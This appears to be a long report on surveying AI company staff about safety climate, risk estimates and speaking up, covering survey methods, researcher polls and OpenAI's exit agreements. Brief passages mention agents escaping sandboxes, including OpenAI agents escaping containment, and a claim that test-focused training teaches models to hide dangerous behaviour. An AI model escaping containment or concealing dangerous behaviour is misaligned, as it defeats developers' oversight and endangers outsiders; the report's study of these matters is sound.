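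Edmondson used a different check, the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike people are within a team than across teams. It was 0.39 for psychological safety but only 0.03 for how motivated people felt, which makes sense because motivation is individual. Employees' estimates of the danger from AI may be more like motivation, in which case we would learn little about a team from its average estimate.

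### Whether climate scores predict accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It found that a group's safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it examined. Workers' own knowledge and motivation were more closely related than safety climate to how safely they behaved.

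An association between safety climate and injuries does not show that climate came first. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their managers lower. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from studies that counted them before it. For groups, a better climate was correlated with fewer later injuries (−0.24), and more injuries were correlated slightly more strongly with a worse climate afterwards (−0.29).

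Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than climate predicts injuries. The evidence for that ranking is thin, with only 10 results for one direction of prediction and 11 for the other. Most come from small samples, and the margins of error overlap heavily. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individual and group scores, found the opposite ranking. The safer conclusion is that climate and injuries probably influence each other, and that climate predicts later injuries weakly, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries.

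Climate scores also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, as one would expect if managers, equipment and procedures change after the survey. AI companies change quickly, so a climate score from January might be a poor guide to conditions there by summer.

These results may not apply to AI developers. Factory injuries are common enough to count and happen to the people who answer the questionnaire, whereas the worst harms from AI would be rare or unprecedented and would mostly fall on outsiders. Developers could instead study smaller failures, such as agents escaping from a sandbox, but the safety climate also affects whether people report them. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A lab that records more incidents might therefore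 have engineers who are more willing to report them.

### Interviews and how researchers code them

A questionnaire can only cover topics the researcher has already thought of. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same main questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. For example, she might ask each engineer to describe the last time something about a model worried them, then ask what they did next and who replied.

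Researchers compare the interviews by coding the transcripts, which means labelling passages according to a written list of definitions. If an engineer says, "I told my manager the sandbox leaked, and he said we'd fix it after launch," a coder might label this as "voice" and "schedule pressure", and also as "override" if the manager made the decision. Two people usually code the same transcripts separately and compare their labels, then discuss the differences and clarify the definitions.

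High agreement between coders can be misleading when a label is rare. If two coders each apply a label to 10 per cent of passages at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of passages by chance, mostly because both leave the passage unlabelled. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. If two coders used the label equally often but agreed on 91 per cent of passages, their kappa would be only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

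Interviews and questionnaires work well together. Edmondson began with 17 interviews and sat in on eight team meetings. She grouped what people told her into themes, such as respect for each other's abilities, and turned some of the themes into survey statements. Another researcher, who did not know the survey results, interviewed 31 managers about how the teams were set up and scored their answers, which gave Edmondson an independent check on that part of her survey. After the survey, she went back to teams with very high or very low scores for learning to find out how they worked.

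Edmondson's method would suit AI developers, where outsiders may not know which questions to ask. But even well-coded interviews provide evidence only about the people who agreed to talk.

### Anonymity and proof of employment

AI companies are small enough that a few harmless details can identify someone. A lab may have only one security engineer in London who joined in 2021. Averages can also reveal one person's answer. If a report gives an average of 4.0 for a team of six and 4.6 for the same team without its manager, readers can calculate totals of 24 and 23 and see that the manager answered 1. Survey organisers can reduce this risk by withholding results for very small groups and for overlapping groups whose totals readers could subtract.

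Confidentiality duties also limit what staff can tell outside researchers. An employee may be unable to describe an alarming test on an unreleased model without breaking her contract, though she could probably say whether anyone answered her concern about it. Employers can ask about secret work, and some developers poll their staff when they assess a new model. But an employee may doubt that a survey run by her employer is anonymous.

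An outside organisation that surveys employees has to confirm that respondents work at AI companies, but the easiest proof, a work email address, would reveal who they are.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has tried to solve this with an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, with questions about concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels available. It is therefore mostly about whether employees speak up or stay silent, and less about how dangerous they think AI is.

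AIWI promises not to track IP addresses or use cookies. It advises people to use a personal device on a private network, since an employer may monitor a work laptop. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers, and people who prefer to talk can book an encrypted interview under an email alias.

AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly through how it recruits them. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, asks small questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses that suggest bad faith. These checks should stop casual pranksters, but a former employee or a well-informed journalist might pass them, and a real employee in an unusual job might fail.

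AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but the page's list of checks includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The two could be compatible if AIWI records only timings and page movements that can't be linked to a person, but an employee worried about privacy would want AIWI to say so explicitly.

Letting people leave out their employer protects them but limits what the survey can measure. Researchers can't calculate a company's climate, or check whether its staff agree, without knowing which respondents work there. AIWI has said it does not intend to compare or rank companies, so this limit matters less for its purposes. It has promised to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

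### The people who do not answer

Even an anonymous survey can mislead if most employees don't answer it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of them answer, and 60 per cent of those 200, or 120 people, are worried about safety. Based on the survey alone, the share of all employees who are worried could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the other 800 are worried, to 92 per cent, if all of them are.

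Survey reports often give a much smaller margin of error, which for 200 answers would be about 7 percentage points either way, or slightly less after allowing for the size of the company. But that margin assumes that the 200 were selected at random, and people usually decide for themselves whether to answer. Worried staff may be more likely to answer because they want to be heard, or less likely because they fear being identified. If the people who did not answer were half as likely to be worried as those who did, the true share of worried staff would be 36 per cent.

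A higher response rate narrows the range, whose width equals the share of people who did not answer. If 88 per cent of staff had answered, as in the factories Zohar and Luria studied, the range would have been 12 points wide, from about 53 to 65 per cent. A researcher with fewer answers can work hard to reach a random sample of the people who did not reply. Weighting each department by its share of staff also helps, but only if the people in a department who answer think like those who don't.

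In an open survey, which anyone with the link can take, the organiser may not know how many employees saw the invitation and so may be unable to calculate a response rate.

### Ratings from outside

Researchers who can't reach staff can study what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

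Governance makes up a quarter of the total. It includes risk culture and speak-up culture (how far a company encourages staff to raise concerns). The median governance score was 20 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 49 per cent, followed by G42, an Emirati company, at 38 per cent and OpenAI at 35 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The governance score also covers audits, board oversight and transparency, so a company could score well without promising much about its culture.

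Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also depend on what the raters choose to read. In this study, Meta scored 21 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

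A written policy doesn't measure employees' attitudes, because a few people can write it without changing what anyone else thinks. Many employees may never have read it or may not trust it, and a company with no written policy on the subject may have teams that argue openly every day. AIWI says in its *Call on AI Companies* that its ratings of whistleblowing policies cover only how open companies are about their policies and outcomes, and not their culture or past retaliation. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing indicator where it relies on published policies.

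Policies are still worth rating, because employees can hold a company only to promises it has made. To test whether the ratings also reflect what staff experience, a researcher could give the same climate questionnaire to employees of all twelve companies and compare the results with the governance scores. With only twelve companies, however, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between climate and safety audits in Zohar and Luria's factories was 0.46, which would not have been significant in a sample that small.

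## What surveys and interviews of AI workers have found

Researchers have surveyed the AI profession as a whole several times but have rarely reached the staff of the leading developers. A university lecturer with one conference paper and an engineer who trains models at OpenAI both count as AI researchers, but only the engineer sees unreleased models and owns company shares that she could lose by leaving. It therefore helps to know who answered a survey when interpreting its results.

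### Private interviews at four labs

Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on advanced AI for the US State Department, made an early attempt to collect lab employees' concerns. For the report, it spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It quoted some employees without naming them or their companies (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, TIME).

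One employee worried that their lab had become lax about safety because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab had no adequate way to contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that could do most tasks at least as well as a person), although the lab thought it might build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought security at many labs was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing models.

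The report also cites an expert with direct knowledge of one lab who believed the lab was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can give a model extra training to pass them. According to the report, such training more easily teaches a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to lose it.

These concerns are specific enough to check. A lab can hire people to try to steal its models, and can test a model on questions its developers have never seen. A few detailed complaints may be more useful to a security team than a large survey in which most employees say they are "concerned".

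However, the interviews can't show how many employees agreed. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and a co-author of the report, described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. The people who speak to a project with that reputation will mostly be worried ones. Perrigo does not say how many of the 200 experts worked at the labs.

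The authors also wanted to influence policy, arguing that advanced AI was a serious risk to national security and recommending how the US government should respond. They wanted regulators to rely less on safety tests, and they thought that attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the government directly helped protect them. Alarming quotations from insiders support these recommendations, and the authors chose which ones to print, so the quotations may not be typical, though this is no reason to doubt that people said them.

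Harris told Perrigo that the people who track the risks most closely are often the most worried, though their worry may have led them to that work.

The interviews describe an earlier period. The companies have since published or rewritten their safety policies and built far more capable models. One employee's concern looks better founded after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them. But Gladstone did not say which lab the employee worked for, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee was right about that lab.

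Some complaints have persisted. In 2024, employees told Gladstone that they worried about how managers' incentives affected decisions, and in 2026, staff told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Because different interviewers heard these complaints more than two years apart, one group with an agenda is unlikely to have invented them, but neither set of interviewees was a random sample.

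### The claim that 82 per cent stay silent

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos 2026) reported a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity.

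The survey came from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. To interpret its figure, a reader would need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how it checked that they build AI. "AI worker" could mean a researcher at Anthropic or a salesperson at a firm that has added a chatbot to its website. If the agency recruited people by advertising a survey about silence, it would mostly have heard from those who had experienced it. Without these details, the survey shows only that some people who described themselves as AI workers remember keeping quiet, and it can't be used to estimate how many staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind have done so.

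The wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample, because an engineer who didn't mention a made-up citation in a demonstration would count the same as one who hid a sandbox escape. But the article's headline mentions only safety. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so some of the unspoken concerns may have been about exaggerated marketing.

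The figure also seems to cover any occasion, however long ago, and even rare events become likely over enough time. If an employee has a 5 per cent chance each month of keeping quiet about a concern, the chance that she never does so in three years is 0.95^36, or about 16 per cent. After three years, about 84 per cent of such employees would therefore answer yes, even though 95 per cent of them held nothing back in a typical month.

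Workers who keep quiet in a meeting may tell their managers privately afterwards. People in other workplaces often keep quiet too, so a high rate of silence among AI workers means little without a comparison. A better survey would ask respondents about their most serious safety concern in the past year and whether they told anyone who could act on it.

### What worries researchers most

Surveys of published researchers have more clearly defined samples, but they focus less on employees of AI labs. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question: "What worries you most about AI?" The respondents worked in industry, academia and government. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 answers.

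Karanam read the answers and labelled them by hand, after the team had experimented with automated methods. The label "existential risk" covered fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers received it, which put it sixteenth in a table of 50 categories. Some of the others were:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
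| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

More researchers mentioned hype than existential risk, and a few worried that progress would stall. One respondent whose answer fell under "malicious use" said they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue and were more concerned about what people do with much less intelligent systems.

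The 3.4 per cent figure depends partly on how Karanam divided the categories. For example, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" counted as unspecified safety, and a worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" had its own category. The shares for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment add up to 12 per cent. That overestimates how many people fear a catastrophe, because one answer could receive several labels and some of these answers were about present-day systems. A broader definition would therefore give a figure between 3.4 and 12 per cent, which is still a small minority.

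Karanam found that the share of respondents naming existential risk was similar in industry and academia. This is the most relevant result for AI developers because it suggests that working for a company does not by itself make people much more or less likely to name extinction as their main concern. But "industry" covers many kinds of company, and few respondents probably worked at the leading labs. Only about 126 people in the whole survey were classified as naming existential risk, so a moderate difference between the two groups would be hard to detect.

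### What probability they give to a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University.

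AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The article puts this survey's median answer to the same general question at 10 per cent and the mean at 18.3 per cent.

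The median doubled, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers answer 5 per cent or less and the other 49 answer 10 per cent or more. The median is 5 per cent. If two of the people who said 5 now say 10, the median becomes 10 per cent, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The mean in the actual surveys rose by about two points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion shifted.

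Neither average describes the profession well, because researchers disagree so widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Hanania reproduced figures from a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one. A quarter of researchers gave a probability of 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania concluded that there is no consensus for outsiders to rely on. One reader replied that a 2 per cent or a 17 per cent chance of extinction would justify much the same policies. The disagreement matters more inside a company, where a researcher who says 1 per cent and a colleague who says 25 may have to agree on whether to delay a release.

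When AI Impacts combined three versions of its survey question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, as Neel Nanda has done publicly. Geoffrey Irving's public estimate of about 50 per cent is well above the typical answer. The comparison with these lab employees is rough because AI Impacts asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Still, an estimate like Nanda's is not evidence that labs attract unusually frightened people.

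The survey probably under-represents staff of the leading developers, because AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications and these companies have been publishing less in the venues it uses. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate the Hugging Face break-in and the public warnings of September 2026, so they can't show how either affected researchers' views.

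### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers provide good evidence that small differences in wording matter. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer in December 2024 was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the typical answer was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, but the dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may explain some of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) noted that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 survey.

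*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical between surveys. Any bias from the wording was therefore probably similar each time, which makes the trend easier to trust than the dates themselves. In 2016 the typical researcher expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 this had fallen to 18 years.

Answers about catastrophe varied less with the wording of the question. In 2023, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 per cent, according to a passage from the study quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. When asked more broadly how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, 38 per cent gave at least a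 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction.

Some researchers suspect that AI Impacts' funding influences how it frames these questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the group has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other backers of effective altruism who have supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. Many members of this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, treat preventing extinction from AI as a priority. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, told the magazine that some people in the AI community think this focus takes attention away from other issues.

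According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to think aloud while they answer, and uses several wordings of similar questions to see whether the results change. These precautions reduce the risk that one badly chosen phrase produces the result. But its questions about extinction all mention extinction or something close to it, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have worried about unprompted.

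About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, whereas about 3 per cent of UCL's respondents named existential risk in answer to an open question. Both results can be accurate. A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps decades from now, and also see convincing fake videos before every election. If asked what worries her most, she may write "misinformation", even though she would still answer "10" if asked for the probability of disempowerment.

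An open question mostly measures which worries come to mind first, and people had little room for more than one. The percentages in Karanam's table add up to about 137, so the average answer received only about 1.4 labels. An open question will therefore miss many people who take extinction seriously. Asking for a probability makes everyone consider that danger, so the results will include many people who rarely think about it. Those who had never thought about it may pick 5 or 10 percent because those seem like modest numbers.

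The two surveys also had different respondents and ran at different times, so wording may not explain the whole difference. A researcher could measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting one sample in half and asking each half one of the two questions.

Estimates of risk also depend on what respondents assume society will do. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, which would make their low estimates a poor argument against restrictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much such assumptions can matter. It reports a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answer in several rounds and can usually revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The study asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that society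 took practical steps to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. With practical precautions, only five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. If a survey asks employees for a single probability, the organiser would not know which scenario each employee had in mind.

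Experts appear much more alarmed in the Delphi study than in UCL's answers, even about the next five years. This is partly because the study's examples of a catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Long lists may also encourage high estimates, because experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice how high a combined risk their answers imply. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The real risks overlap, so the 85 per cent figure is not a forecast.

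### Who chooses to answer

The Harvard study shows how much survey results can depend on who is recruited. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The median among AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 was 5 per cent.

The study suggests that the large difference probably had several causes, including that audience members had chosen to attend. The question also had an added remark about AI development being "unimpeded", and respondents chose from ranges of probabilities. The event took place more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, and AI had advanced considerably by then. A survey of lab staff that spread mainly through safety discussion groups could have the same self-selection problem.

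The likely direction of the bias is less clear for published researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These respondents might worry less because they expect AI to cure diseases, or worry more because they expect it to become powerful sooner.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, including graduate students and published authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

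Field suggests that this gap in knowledge significantly influences how experts assess the risk. If so, some calm employees might become more worried after reading the arguments. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give safety papers to a random half of a group and compare how worried the two halves are a month later.

The result is some evidence against the idea that calm experts are better informed, at least about safety arguments. It doesn't settle the question for lab employees, who may also know about unpublished tests and safeguards. The survey had only 111 respondents, too few to show much about any one group, such as people who build models for a living.

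### What researchers want done

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, its staff's views on safeguards and delay are more useful than their estimates of extinction risk. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked participants how far they agreed with statements about what "AGI labs" should do, a term it used for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. GovAI's *New Survey* reported a broad consensus in favour of many safety and governance practices. But participants could agree that a lab should take a precaution without giving anything up themselves. A harder test would be to ask employees whether they would still want the precaution if it delayed their own projects by three months. Zohar and Luria's factory questionnaire includes this kind of conflict, which makes it a better model for a staff survey.

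*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a November 2026 survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Movchan Agency's survey, 72 per cent said they would support a pause on AI capabilities. Both results fit the change of mood that lab employees described that autumn, but they don't show that opinion has changed, because that would require asking the same question before and after.

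"Slowing or stopping" also covers very different views. One researcher may want a few more weeks of testing before each release, and another may want governments to ban the largest training runs. Many lab employees believe that a less careful rival would take their company's place if it stopped, so they could support a slowdown across the industry but oppose one at their own company. An executive would need separate answers about each kind of slowdown.

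### The missing survey of lab staff

Several results are consistent across these studies. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and roughly half of AI Impacts' respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher. Far fewer name extinction as their main worry. Distrust of companies' motives also extends beyond the labs. In UCL's survey, 3.9 per cent of answers mentioned the concentration of power, 3.2 per cent mentioned AI driven by profit and 2.1 per cent criticised large technology companies. These answers resemble what some lab employees told Gladstone about their managers' incentives.

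Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at any leading AI developer. AIWI's anonymous survey comes closest, but its respondents are volunteers who don't have to name their employer, so it won't show what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff are worried.

A developer could fill the gap fairly cheaply by giving a university a complete staff list and letting it choose 300 people at random. If all of them answered, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The university should begin with an open question about worries, because asking about human extinction first would influence the answers. It could then ask employees to estimate a probability under stated assumptions and to choose between a safeguard and a launch date. If the groups were large enough to protect respondents' anonymity, publishing separate results for safety, research and product staff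 would show whether the worried employees are concentrated in a few teams.

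## Why staff speak up or stay silent

A survey can show what employees think, but a worried employee may still not tell anyone who could act. Research on ordinary companies has found that people stay silent mainly because they fear that speaking up will harm them or expect it to change nothing.

### Fear and futility

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University published a theory of silence at work. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the theory, starts with managers, who often feel threatened by criticism from below. They avoid asking for it and may show annoyance when it comes anyway. Some also assume that employees only look after themselves, or that top management knows best. Employees notice this and compare experiences, and many conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear few objections and may mistake the silence for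 agreement, as an executive could easily do when nobody raises doubts at a launch meeting.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85 per cent) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns. About a quarter could talk only to certain people or about certain subjects, and most of this group could discuss their own tasks but not wider problems in the organisation. An engineer in that position might report a bug in a safety test but not say that the launch schedule leaves too little time for testing.

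The most common reason for silence was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a complainer, and so damaging valued relationships. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. Many staff could therefore stay silent even at a company that never punishes anyone, because they also care what their colleagues think of them.

The 40 interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so 85 per cent is not a reliable estimate for employees in general. It is close, though, to the 82 per cent of AI workers who told Movchan Agency that they had kept quiet in a meeting. Both samples are poor and the questions differed, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that staff at AI companies are unusually likely to stay silent.

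Some silence involves no decision at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. Their interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog post about the paper, lists five of these unspoken rules:

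- The boss probably identifies with the current way of doing things, so criticising it means criticising the boss.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for your career.

The rule about having solid data before speaking up could be especially harmful at an AI developer. An engineer who sees a model do something odd in two test runs out of a thousand has neither proof of danger nor a fix. If she waits for both, the company may release the model before she speaks up. She may also have learned the rule in an earlier job, so she may stay silent even if her present manager listens well.

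### Weighing the choice

When people do weigh the decision, a simple model captures both fear and futility. An employee speaks up if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, V is how much she values that change, q is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost her.

Suppose an engineer wants another week of testing before a release. She values the week at 100 and thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of getting it by speaking up, so the expected benefit is 10. She puts the chance of retaliation at 20 per cent and the harm it would do her at 40, so the expected harm is 8, and she speaks up. If managers had ignored her last two warnings, she might put her chance of success at only 5 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit to 5, and keep quiet. She would also keep quiet if a colleague had lost a promotion after objecting and she raised her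 estimate of the chance of retaliation to 30 per cent, which increases the expected harm to 12.

An employee may keep a concern to herself because she fears retaliation or because she thinks nobody will act on it. Her manager would see the same silence in either case, but the remedies are different. An anonymous hotline reduces the chance of retaliation but does little for someone who expects her report to be ignored. She would need to see that an earlier report had changed something.

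Under the model, it is hard to explain why employees who think AI could kill everyone would stay silent. If V includes billions of lives, even a tiny chance of changing a decision should outweigh the loss of a job. One explanation is that they doubt any single meeting matters that much. Another is that they would lose their influence as well if the company retaliated. Someone who, like Neel Nanda, stays at a lab because he thinks his work reduces the danger would lose the chance to do that work along with his salary. Milliken and colleagues describe a milder version, in which people who speak up damage the relationships they need to get things done. It can make sense for employees to save their credibility for a more serious problem, though they may keep saving it until they leave.

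The model also leaves out conscience. Some people would feel ashamed of having said nothing, which gives silence a cost of its own.

### When several people know

An employee who has seen a problem may hope that somebody else will report it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n employees have noticed the same flaw in a test. If at least one of them reports it, the company fixes it and each of them gains b. Anyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. Each employee would rather report the flaw than leave it unfixed, but would prefer that someone else report it. They can't coordinate, so each stays silent with some probability s.

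A person who speaks gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 people speaks, and the chance that none of them does is s^(n−1). In equilibrium, when nobody could do better by behaving differently, speaking and silence must be equally good:

b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1)), so s^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that all n people stay silent is s^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is one fifth of the benefit, the results are:

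| Witnesses | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A single witness would always speak, because they gain more from the problem being reported than they lose by reporting it. With more witnesses, each person relies more on the others, so a report becomes less likely even though more people could make one. A company can avoid this by making the report one particular person's job. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does something similar for serious automated alerts.

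The calculation assumes that one report is enough, which is often untrue. A manager might dismiss one complaint as a misunderstanding but take two seriously. If ten witnesses each spoke up 16 per cent of the time, she would hear from at least two of them only about half the time. Worse, if all the employees expected their colleagues to stay silent, nobody might complain, even if speaking up carried very little risk, because a lone complaint would achieve nothing. They would then need to learn that their colleagues agree with them, and a private group chat can be useful for this even if nobody in it has any power.

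The model also assumes that all the witnesses understand the problem, know that others have seen it, and care about it equally. That was not the case before the Hugging Face break-in, when different teams at OpenAI saw different parts of the problem.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI

A contract can make it much more expensive for staff to speak up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, which employees normally keep when they leave. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the annual events where they could sell their equity.

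Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause that allowed it. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed such clawbacks. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

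A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about $2 million. Companies can easily notice public criticism, so someone who had signed would have expected a high chance of losing a large sum by speaking out. In the volunteer's dilemma, raising the loss from speaking from one fifth to one half of the benefit increases the chance that none of ten witnesses speaks from 17 to 46 per cent.

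The agreements covered people who had left and did not forbid current employees from complaining to their managers. They may still have affected current staff, who could see safety researchers leaving without learning why. The secrecy clause made this worse because staff could not tell whether a former colleague was silent because they were content or because they had signed an agreement.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI at OpenAI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This was one former employee's view, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

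### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. It fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that both men were accused of leaking, but could not establish what they had supposedly leaked. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

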